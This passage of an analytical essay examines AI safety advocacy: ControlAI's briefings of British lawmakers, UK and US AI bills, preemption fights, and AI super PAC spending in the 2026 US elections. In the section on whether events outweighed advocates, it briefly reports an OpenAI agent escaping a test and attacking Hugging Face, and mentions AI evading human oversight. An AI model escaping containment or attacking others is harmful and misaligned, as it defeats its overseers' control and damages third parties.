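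Sam Hilton, who later ran the group, describes its work in a chapter of *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021). Between March 2019 and April 2020 the group spent £38,000, mostly on the equivalent of one full-time employee, and its membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75. That is about £730 for each new member, although joining such a group is an even smaller commitment than signing a motion.

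Hilton names one significant success, a House of Lords committee on how Britain assesses and manages risks. The group requested it in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which itself gave peers an obvious reason to want one. Hilton also reports that parliamentarians used the phrase "future generations" about 2.5 times as often in debates after the group began. That figure measures attention, and some of the increase may come from the group's members talking about their own campaign.

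The group also helped the crossbench peer Lord Bird with a bill that would have made ministers and civil servants plan for the long term and created a commissioner to oversee them. Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024), in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, report that the bill passed the Lords but ran out of time in the Commons.

Bird's model was the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which the Welsh parliament passed in 2015. It requires Welsh public bodies to set long-term objectives and take account of them in their decisions. A commissioner can review what they do and recommend changes, but cannot overrule them.

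The best-known test came in June 2019, when the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new motorway around Newport. A public inquiry had recommended building it, and the commissioner had argued against it, citing the Act. Drakeford gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons. The Act probably made the refusal easier to defend, but a road costing more than £1 billion might have failed anyway. Welsh plans and reports that mention future generations are much easier to find than decisions that would clearly have gone the other way without the Act.

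### What academic advisers can claim

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University supported the students who founded the parliamentary group. The centre presents the group as one of six cases in which its researchers engaged with policymakers. For each case, the table lists separately what it produced and what nobody has shown.

| Case | What it produced | What remains unknown |
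|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary group for future generations | A registered group with a growing membership | Whether it changed a government decision |
| Evidence on AI for the House of Lords | A written submission to a committee | Whether the committee would have reached different conclusions without it |
| Lord Bird's bill | Debates in Parliament, but no law | Whether the debates affected later policy |
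| Methods for spotting new risks at the World Health Organization | A system designed with its staff, and two joint publications | Whether the organisation's priorities changed |
| Advice to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government | Recommendations to officials | What officials did with them |
| Talks on the Biological Weapons Convention | A workshop and a report for delegates | Whether any country changed its position |

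The World Health Organization case looks the most promising because the centre helped the organization's staff use the new method for the first time instead of just sending them a report. But all six accounts come from the centre itself. An earlier version, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, calls the cases successful and bases its accounts on interviews with six of the centre's own experts and one outside broker.

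That version acknowledges that officials sometimes never use the advice and that credit can be hard to claim, and its checklist for researchers includes the question of what would have happened without them. The centre made bolder claims in its submission to Britain's national assessment of university research, which rewards influence outside academia. The centre said its research and lobbying had led governments and AI businesses around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it.

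The Cambridge researchers advise colleagues to win over a few devoted members of Parliament rather than many who agree but won't make the subject a priority. Friends of the Earth sought the support of many members because it wanted to show party leaders that a bill would be popular. Two committed members are more useful than 400 signatures to a group that needs someone to ask questions and draft amendments.

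The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, helped the Cambridge researchers make contacts and prepare for their Cabinet Office meetings. It also claims to have influenced how Britain plans for extreme risks, and the timing is consistent with that. In 2021 its report *Future Proof* called for a government chief risk officer, and the House of Lords committee on risk made a similar recommendation that December. A year later the government created a head of resilience.

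But the pandemic had already exposed weaknesses in Britain's planning, and the new post was not quite what either had asked for. Hilton's group can also claim credit for the committee, the committee for its recommendation, and the think tank for making the proposal first. The public order of events can't establish whose proposal officials were working from, though internal Cabinet Office documents might.

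### Timing, drafts and forgotten failures

The two campaigns that produced major laws each had a proposal in circulation soon after politicians began to care about the issue. Both also relied on existing relationships. The atomic scientists had worked together during the war, and Friends of the Earth had local groups that knew how to lobby an MP. Somebody from each campaign's side also helped write the law, Condon as McMahon's adviser and Worthington as a member of Miliband's team.

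Failed campaigns may have had these features too, so copying them may not lead to success. Suppose 100 groups campaign for a law, 80 with a finished draft and 20 without, and 5% of each succeed. Four of the five winners will have had a draft. Someone who studied only the winners would conclude that having a draft matters a lot, even though groups without one were just as likely to succeed.

Published comparisons often have this weakness. The one by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, all of which it describes as well known and relatively successful. It also discloses its authors' ties to ControlAI. A fairer test would follow every campaign that began in a given year, much as Baumgartner and colleagues did with 98 issues in Washington.

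Past failures suggest that skill and preparation are not enough. In July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country detailed surrender terms and a chance to accept them. Truman used the bomb the following month. The scientists knew as much about the bomb in July as they did in October, but the project was still secret, so they could not appeal to Congress or the public.

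Friends of the Earth had used the same method, lobbying MPs through their constituents, in earlier campaigns for laws on home energy and road traffic. Carter and Childs call those campaigns much less successful. The group learned from the earlier campaigns to ask for annual targets, and for a government bill instead of a private member's bill.

The group's partners tried to repeat the Big Ask in seven European countries, starting in 2008. The financial crisis soon pushed climate change down the agenda, and it was harder to put pressure on individual politicians where voters choose between party lists. Several countries, including Denmark and Ireland, passed climate laws years later, but Carter and Childs do not try to establish whether the campaigns contributed.

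Campaigners in Hungary came close to getting a bill passed. They had a draft, the backing of more than 400 civil society groups and the support of parliament's environment committee. The fossil fuel lobby opposed the bill, and the government withdrew it just before the April 2010 election. The new government had no interest in reviving it.

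## AI safety groups: briefing lawmakers and backing bills

AI safety groups, like the climate campaigners in Hungary, have found that legislators' support is not enough. They have won over many legislators in Britain and the United States, but ministers, governors and presidents have mostly decided which of their proposals survive.

### From a cold email to a public statement

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three staff on the work and no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of the staff, describes the method. The team first looked for lawmakers who were already interested in AI, but this was slow, so it began emailing others who had never mentioned the subject. It kept following up until someone answered, offered a 45-minute briefing, and ended by asking the lawmaker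 to sign a public statement and suggest a colleague to contact.

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from asking ChatGPT to do small tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. The legislators in Zelizer's veterans trial were similarly short of information, but several of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed said that technology firms also often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

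A lawmaker has little reason to believe a campaigner who says AI could cause human extinction, so García Martínez opens the briefing with a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The lawmaker gets a copy along with the list of signatories, which includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A warning from people who profit from a product is more informative than one from its opponents, just as an advocate's refusal to endorse a bill is more informative than an endorsement. Some lawmakers suspect the executives of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists agree with the executives, and that some employees risked shares worth millions of dollars to speak out.

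ControlAI then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public can use them. It also cites a YouGov poll it commissioned, in which 87% of the British public supported requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release. The poll shows MPs that the position is respectable, but not that anyone will base their vote on it.

Not everyone was receptive. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Lawmakers and staff rarely disagreed openly, though, and García Martínez warns other campaigners not to read much into politeness. The team judged a meeting by whether the lawmaker acted afterwards, for example by signing the statement, making an introduction or sponsoring an event in Parliament.

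### One in three, or one in two

The statement's signatories note that leading scientists and AI executives have called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, and that specialised AI helps growth and public services. They agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

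By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Two debates in the Lords followed. Hansard records that in the January 2026 debate, a peer asked ministers to acknowledge the extinction threat publicly, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban.

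García Martínez reports that one in three of the lawmakers the team met later signed. Andrea (2026), in ControlAI's summary of its results up to January 2026, puts the share at about one in two, and lgonza gives 48.5%. These figures cover different periods, and lgonza's uses stricter criteria, counting only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting and excluding anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began.

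Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings would give a misleading 78%, far above the 48.5% under the stricter rule. If each meeting was with a different undecided lawmaker, the lower rate means that about 78 people signed after a meeting and about 47 signed some other way. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to these emails, so most of the 47 must have signed for another reason.

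The signing rate also seems to have risen a lot. About 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, or one in three. If the other 55 signatures came from the next 90 meetings, 61% of those meetings succeeded. The team may have improved its pitch, which García Martínez says it kept revising. A longer list of signatories is also easier to join, and the news about AI was becoming more alarming. Or some of the first 70 lawmakers may have signed months later, which would raise the later figure even if the meetings hadn't improved.

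Neither number measures how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded. Lawmakers who give 45 minutes to a stranger warning about AI are probably more open to the warning than those who ignore five emails. Some would have supported the campaign without a briefing, just from reading the news. Because ControlAI planned to contact every lawmaker, it could have measured the briefings' effect by randomising the order in which it contacted them.

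### Against eight other campaigns

lgonza's post ranks ControlAI's recruitment among the fastest of nine British campaigns and recommends giving the group more money. Its two authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded that community, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. These ties matter because much of the comparison depends on judgement, including the authors' decision to rate ControlAI's request of lawmakers as "high" in difficulty.

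The table shows five of the campaigns. The yearly rates are simple averages.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | What they agreed to | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 16 months | A statement on AI risk and regulation | 94 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | A referendum on leaving the European Union | 87 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | A particular climate and nature bill | 45 |
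| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Broad environmental principles | 9 |
| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Membership of parliamentary groups on poverty and health | 9 |

ControlAI leads partly because it counts more kinds of lawmaker. Counting only MPs, it had recruited about 46 in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs at the same yearly rate, and they backed an actual bill. The People's Pledge recruited MPs about two and a half times as fast as either. These other campaigns had the advantage of starting with a familiar issue and often with friends in Parliament. But the first supporters are usually the easiest to find, so it would be fairer to compare ControlAI with Zero Hour's first 16 months than with its five-year average.

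The remaining campaigns are even less alike. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, a Palestinian solidarity group signed up local councillors, and a faction of Conservative MPs wrote letters to a newspaper. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which ended in the Climate Change Act, asked MPs only to sign a motion.

Labour MPs who signed ControlAI's statement probably took little political risk, because they were asking their party to do what it had already promised. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out that Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The language about extinction was more unusual, and García Martínez recalls people saying at the outset that no lawmaker would accept it. Getting so many to sign was an achievement, but signing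 is a weaker commitment than supporting a specific restriction that ministers oppose.

lgonza also compares ControlAI with its opponents. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI. ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, industry had almost nine meetings for every one with anybody else, and Google and its DeepMind laboratory alone had 37, against 28 for all non-industry voices combined. lgonza is careful to say that ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and that a meeting with a minister and a briefing for a backbencher are not the same thing. But the second point is a problem for ControlAI as well as for the comparison, since ministers control the government's bills and most of Parliament's time.

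### Britain since May 2026

The number of supporters has barely changed. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still put it at "more than 125" on 30 July. Either recruitment had slowed or ControlAI had moved its three advisers to other work, which would make sense because by then it had specific proposals to promote.

The first was the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that ControlAI had worked on with Alex Sobel. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a record of the Commons debate on 16 June, gives the full text. The amendment is more cautious than its nickname, the "kill switch", suggests. Ministers could make regulations letting them shut down a data centre, but only when an AI system had already helped to compromise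 an important network and the result threatened catastrophe. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the data centre's operator could go to the High Court. Operators would also have to hold regular emergency exercises. Every six months the government would report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence.

An amendment without the government's support rarely survives a vote. On the same day, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a milder one, which asked only for a strategy on dependence on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). In September the government also rejected the kill switch, on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*,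 2026).

Andy Burnham had become prime minister in the meantime, and his AI minister now attended cabinet. Sobel treated this as an opportunity. On 8 September he introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban superintelligence and create powers to monitor and restrict work that leads towards it. The bill defines a superintelligent system by what the system could do to the state, such as making the authorities unable to carry out their functions, so a court would not have to measure intelligence. According to Out-Law, offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

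Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. Stan lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. They also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build a coalition for an international agreement. They were far fewer than the 125 who had backed regulation in general. The letter may have been circulated in a hurry, and the two lists may contain different people, but a drop of about this size is to be expected when the request changes to a ban with criminal penalties. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

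Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted legislation. In the same month, it called for a comprehensive AI bill with a new system of oversight, as The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reported. The committee was concerned about human rights, so its reasons for wanting a law differed from ControlAI's.

The government acted in October, but did not move towards a ban. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider stronger powers in the cyber bill, plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, and look for ways to collect reports of near misses. It listed loss of control, where AI systems evade human oversight, among the risks. A week later the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections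 against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith explains that this could reach a foreign AI company, because the company may count as a critical supplier if a British energy firm or data centre relies on its model.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a new law to regulate the most advanced AI. He told the BBC that such a law might lead to Britain losing access to the newest models, and that independent testing before release should not be legally required (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). That week the head of MI6 had said such testing should become the norm. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

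Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. If the EU's AI Act explains the whole difference, strict regulation delays or blocks about four more releases in a hundred, which is a drawback but not obviously a prohibitive one. Officials also fear that regulation would lead American companies to stop giving early access to their models to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models. Companies provide this access by agreement and can withdraw it, which gives ministers a reason not to regulate them. ControlAI's briefings to backbenchers do little to address this problem, and a proposal that protected early access would probably do more to persuade ministers than another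 hundred signatures.

### The Center for AI Policy in Washington

The Center for AI Policy, a small American non-profit founded in 2023, had already tried to persuade Congress directly. It met congressional staff, held panel discussions for them and published a weekly newsletter on AI policy. In February 2025 it brought university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate how AI could be misused. The demonstrations were a sensible way to reach the people García Martínez describes, who have only used a clumsy chatbot and find the warnings hard to believe.

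Its main proposal was a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a licence from a new federal agency, which would also have had emergency powers. Congress did not pass it or any similar bill.

In May 2025 the centre's director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP* that the group's usual funders had declined to keep funding it and that it would close within 30 days without new money. It closed that year. Green-Lowe had warned that closing would damage relationships with congressional offices and make things harder for whoever came next.

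The closure is weak evidence about whether the method worked. If a policy window has a 10% chance of opening in any year, as assumed earlier, a group that operates for two years has an 81% chance of never seeing one. The absence of a law after two years was therefore not much of a reason by itself for the funders' decision, though they may have had good reasons, such as doubts about the centre's judgement or a belief that Congress would never accept licences.

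ControlAI has since taken up similar work in Washington. By May 2026, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over about nine months, according to lgonza. It was also working with legislators outside Britain on bans like Sobel's, Out-Law reported. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The bill has very little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Because its sponsors are two of the country's most prominent progressives, it could also associate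 the idea with one party, as happened to several of the state bills that Jacobson and colleagues studied.

### Three bills in two states

Advocates have done better in the states, where the same party often controls the legislature and the governor's office.

| Bill | Main backers | What went | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | State senator Scott Wiener, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | A new state regulator, criminal penalties for false safety statements, most lawsuits before harm occurs | Nothing in law: the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
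| SB 53, California | Wiener, Encode, the Secure AI Project | Independent audits, along with SB 1047's rules on testing and liability | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York | Assembly member Alex Bores, state senator Andrew Gounardes, Encode | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and 90% of the maximum fine | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours, an oversight office, fines of up to $3 million |

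SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several investors opposed it. In August 2024, Wiener accepted many amendments, including some that Anthropic had requested. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed the bill comfortably.

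The concessions won votes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and without regard to whether they were used in risky settings. Softer penalties could not have met this objection, because it concerned the bill's basic design. Campaigners had negotiated mostly with legislators and companies, but the final decision was the governor's.

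The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047, helped lead Newsom's expert panel. Wiener based SB 53 on the panel's advice, so the bill had the authority of a former opponent behind it. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

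SB 53 probably changed company behaviour less than its history suggests. Leading developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and the law mainly penalises them if they stop or don't follow their plans. This is useful when companies are racing each other. But the law requires much less than the first bill would have, and it does not let the state stop a dangerous release.

New York's governor also resisted a bill that the legislature had passed. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025 with large majorities and its ban on unreasonably risky releases intact. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after Bores and Gounardes agreed to replace much of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which is far shorter than California's, and gained an office in the state's financial regulator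 to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. Bores ran for Congress and became a target of AI industry super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

All three bills lost the parts that would have let the state or a court judge whether a model was safe enough. The two that became law still require companies to disclose information, which costs companies less and is hard to oppose in public. Incident reports may also give legislators evidence for stronger laws later, if the current laws last long enough to produce the reports and somebody reads them.

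### Preemption

Congress can override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate considered a softer version that tied the ban to federal broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

AI safety groups lobbied against the moratorium, but so did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the amendment that removed it, wanted to protect children online and preserve a Tennessee law on artificial copies of singers' voices. The safety groups helped, but the coalition would have been strong without them. The Senate removed the moratorium by a margin of 98 votes, so it is hard for any one group to claim that it made the difference, although the margin was that wide partly because senators abandoned the moratorium once it was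 clearly going to lose.

Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funds. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it can discourage a governor from signing one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later anyway. Because her changes left two large states with nearly the same rules, companies also have less reason to complain about a patchwork.

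The bipartisan draft of 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years instead of ten. The draft is harder for safety groups to judge than the moratorium was, because a national law could offer something in exchange. If Congress passed rules as strong as California's SB 53 and they were enforced nationwide, giving up the state law might be a good trade. If it passed weaker rules or none, three years would be a long time to go without state protections. A group that opposes all preemption keeps its coalition together but has no part in writing the national standard.

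### Did events do more than advocates?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of leading AI models, which no campaign had persuaded it to do. That spring, Anthropic had decided that its Mythos model, which was exceptionally good at hacking, was too dangerous for general release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes what followed. An executive order set up a voluntary framework for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its own models at the government's request.

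Within days, the decision to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 came up in the Commons debate on Sobel's amendment. The chair of the science and technology committee cited it as a reason for Britain to worry about its dependence on American technology.

The Center for AI Policy called for licences in 2024, and a year after it closed the country had what Lawfare's analysis calls a licensing system in practice. There is little reason to credit the centre. The administration had spent the previous year fighting AI regulation, and it changed course after a model with alarming abilities appeared. It then used export controls, a power it already had and could apply immediately, rather than anyone's model bill. Kingdon's theory suggests that groups should keep a draft law ready for a crisis, but the executive branch may not need a new law when it wants to act quickly.

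The content of a decision is often a better clue to its causes than its date, because policy driven by events should address what those events revealed, while policy driven by campaigners should resemble what they asked for. By this test, events explain most of what governments have done. The American steps dealt with hacking and foreign access. The British measures of October dealt with cyber incidents, near misses and runaway agents, a few months after an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Neither government supports Sobel's bill or the Sanders bill, which are about superintelligence and extinction.

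The British reference to loss of control is probably not an exception, even though ControlAI had pressed that point in every briefing, because ministers used the idea early. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez quotes the speech as useful to show lawmakers. Kyle was drawing on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio, so researchers seem to have reached him before the campaigners did.

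Advocates can reply that after an accident, somebody has to argue that an escaped agent is an early sign of something worse and not just a software fault, and that it helps if legislators have heard the argument before. This is plausible, and at least 125 British lawmakers have heard the argument. But it is hard to test, because the Trump administration has refused to release information on how its framework operates, and outsiders cannot see whose advice shaped it.

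Executive action is faster than legislation but also quicker to reverse. Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, and by September Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. If events are what prompt governments to act, advocates may add the most by getting a temporary order turned into law before the alarm fades, though nobody has yet done this in Washington.

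### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks the AI safety movement wrongly prioritizes research over advocacy. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He argued that a few researchers can supply many advocates with ideas, but that no discovery will persuade Congress on its own. In another post, *Orphaned Policies*, he listed proposals he considered worth pursuing that hardly anybody was turning into legislation.

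ControlAI's leaders hold a similar view. Andrea argues that international action against superintelligence will need money, diplomatic effort and political will, and that governments will not commit these to a danger they have barely heard of, so awareness has to come first. The group's reports describe its British campaign as proof that this works. That claim is premature, because the evidence so far consists of signatures, debates and bills that the government opposes.

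The ratio of researchers to advocates is a weak argument for either side. Many people do both jobs. A researcher who writes a report may also explain it to a minister's adviser, and might have more influence than a full-time lobbyist. More importantly, the ratio doesn't show where one more person would do the most good. If nobody knew what a good law looked like, even three researchers for every advocate would be too few.

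Nobody seems to have good answers yet to some of the questions that AI bills raise. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over how to decide which models are dangerous, which is at least partly a technical question. Advocates also need a substantive answer to Reynolds's objection that a country without its own leading AI companies cannot regulate those of other countries. SB 53 became law after a panel of researchers gave a reluctant Newsom terms he could accept, but he convened that panel only because campaigners had already put a bill on his desk.

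Another made-up example shows why the best mix of research and lobbying depends on timing. A draft law worth 40 units has a 5% chance of passing. A year of research would raise its worth to 60, which adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, and a year of lobbying would raise its chance to 8%, which adds 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 units. Now suppose an accident raises the chance of passing to 30%. The finished research would then add 0.30 × 20 = 6 units, while lobbying that still adds three percentage points would add only 1.2. But research takes a year and an alarmed government may act in a week, so the research has to be finished before the accident.

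The example understates what some lobbyists can add in a crisis. A group that an official already trusts could add far more than three points, though one the official has never met might add nothing. Trust takes as long to build as a good draft, so a group can use the time when a government is not interested to do the technical work, settle the definitions, and get to know the people who would handle an emergency. These include civil servants, who usually stay when ministers leave. ControlAI did much of its early work this way, briefing lawmakers a year or more before most of them had a reason to care. It has directed far less of that effort at the officials who would write the rules.

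## AI money and voters in the 2026 US elections

Besides lobbying lawmakers, a group can try to change who gets elected. In the 2026 US midterms, both supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules spent heavily on congressional races. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend without limit but are barred from giving to candidates or coordinating spending with them.

### Two networks and their donors

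Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026).

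Public First started some months later to oppose it. The network, led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, consists of a non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. Its priorities include more openness from AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). By the end of June, the non-profit said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

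Anthropic (2026) says it has given the non-profit $40 million in two donations, neither of which can be used to influence the election of any candidate. The press had assumed they could be, and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither side disclosed the restriction on the first gift until the newsletter asked. The press's mistake probably helped Public First, because Anthropic's apparent support made the network seem a more serious rival to Leading the Future.

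The restriction may also matter less than it seems. Tax rules are usually read as requiring this kind of non-profit to spend less than half its money on election campaigns. If Public First Action spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections without exceeding that limit.

### Influencing politicians who are never attacked

Super PACs try to elect friendly candidates, but they also hope to influence politicians they spend nothing on. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, made this approach famous in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, attacking a few candidates who want regulation the funders oppose, and rewarding allies in both parties.

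Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one candidate for Congress. Its original $100 million would have paid for about 12 campaigns of that size, but all 535 members of Congress could worry about being next. Suppose, hypothetically, that a member thinks there is a 10% chance that sponsoring an AI bill will provoke a campaign that cuts their chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers their chance of re-election by an average of one percentage point, which may be enough to deter them if few voters care about AI. A rival network can reduce this risk by promising to defend the sponsor.

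This may explain why the networks' ads mostly weren't about AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' super PACs spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided the subject. The ads only had to make voters like or dislike the candidate, and other politicians knew who had paid for them and why.

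### New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a higher figure of $19 million for Bores, probably because it includes allied super PACs. Sledge calculates from campaign records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42% of their primary spending.

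Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

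At most, therefore, Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress without changing how the district's member is likely to vote on AI. That may still have benefited the group, since Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that a member's effort matters as well as their vote. Bores had specialised in AI regulation and would probably have spent more time on it than Lasher will.

It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores told The Intercept that the money had made AI a more prominent issue. But Bores also had at least $13 million of spending in his favour, which could have produced the same rise without any backlash. Lasher was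 the favourite anyway and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. When Axios asked about the result, Leading the Future did not claim credit and said only that it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework.

The attacks did not frighten every politician who supports AI regulation. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a state Senate race after criticising AI super PACs and refusing to give up on AI policy. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. One state race is weak evidence about Congress, but this result is harder to attribute to the later national swing towards Democrats in November.

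### How much they spent in total

Published totals differ because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs on Transformer's tracker by 6 November, as reported by Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together, of which crypto spent about $170 million |
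| $125 million | Money Leading the Future says it raised, some of which it did not spend |

The gap between the first two totals is small enough that it could come from a few committees that only one tracker counts. Even spending on a single race can be uncertain. Estimates of what Leading the Future spent on South Carolina's Senate race range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports.

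Supporters of stricter rules spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million total, and the industry side spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future had lost some of its donors by then. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and that Ron Conway, another large donor, regretted giving.

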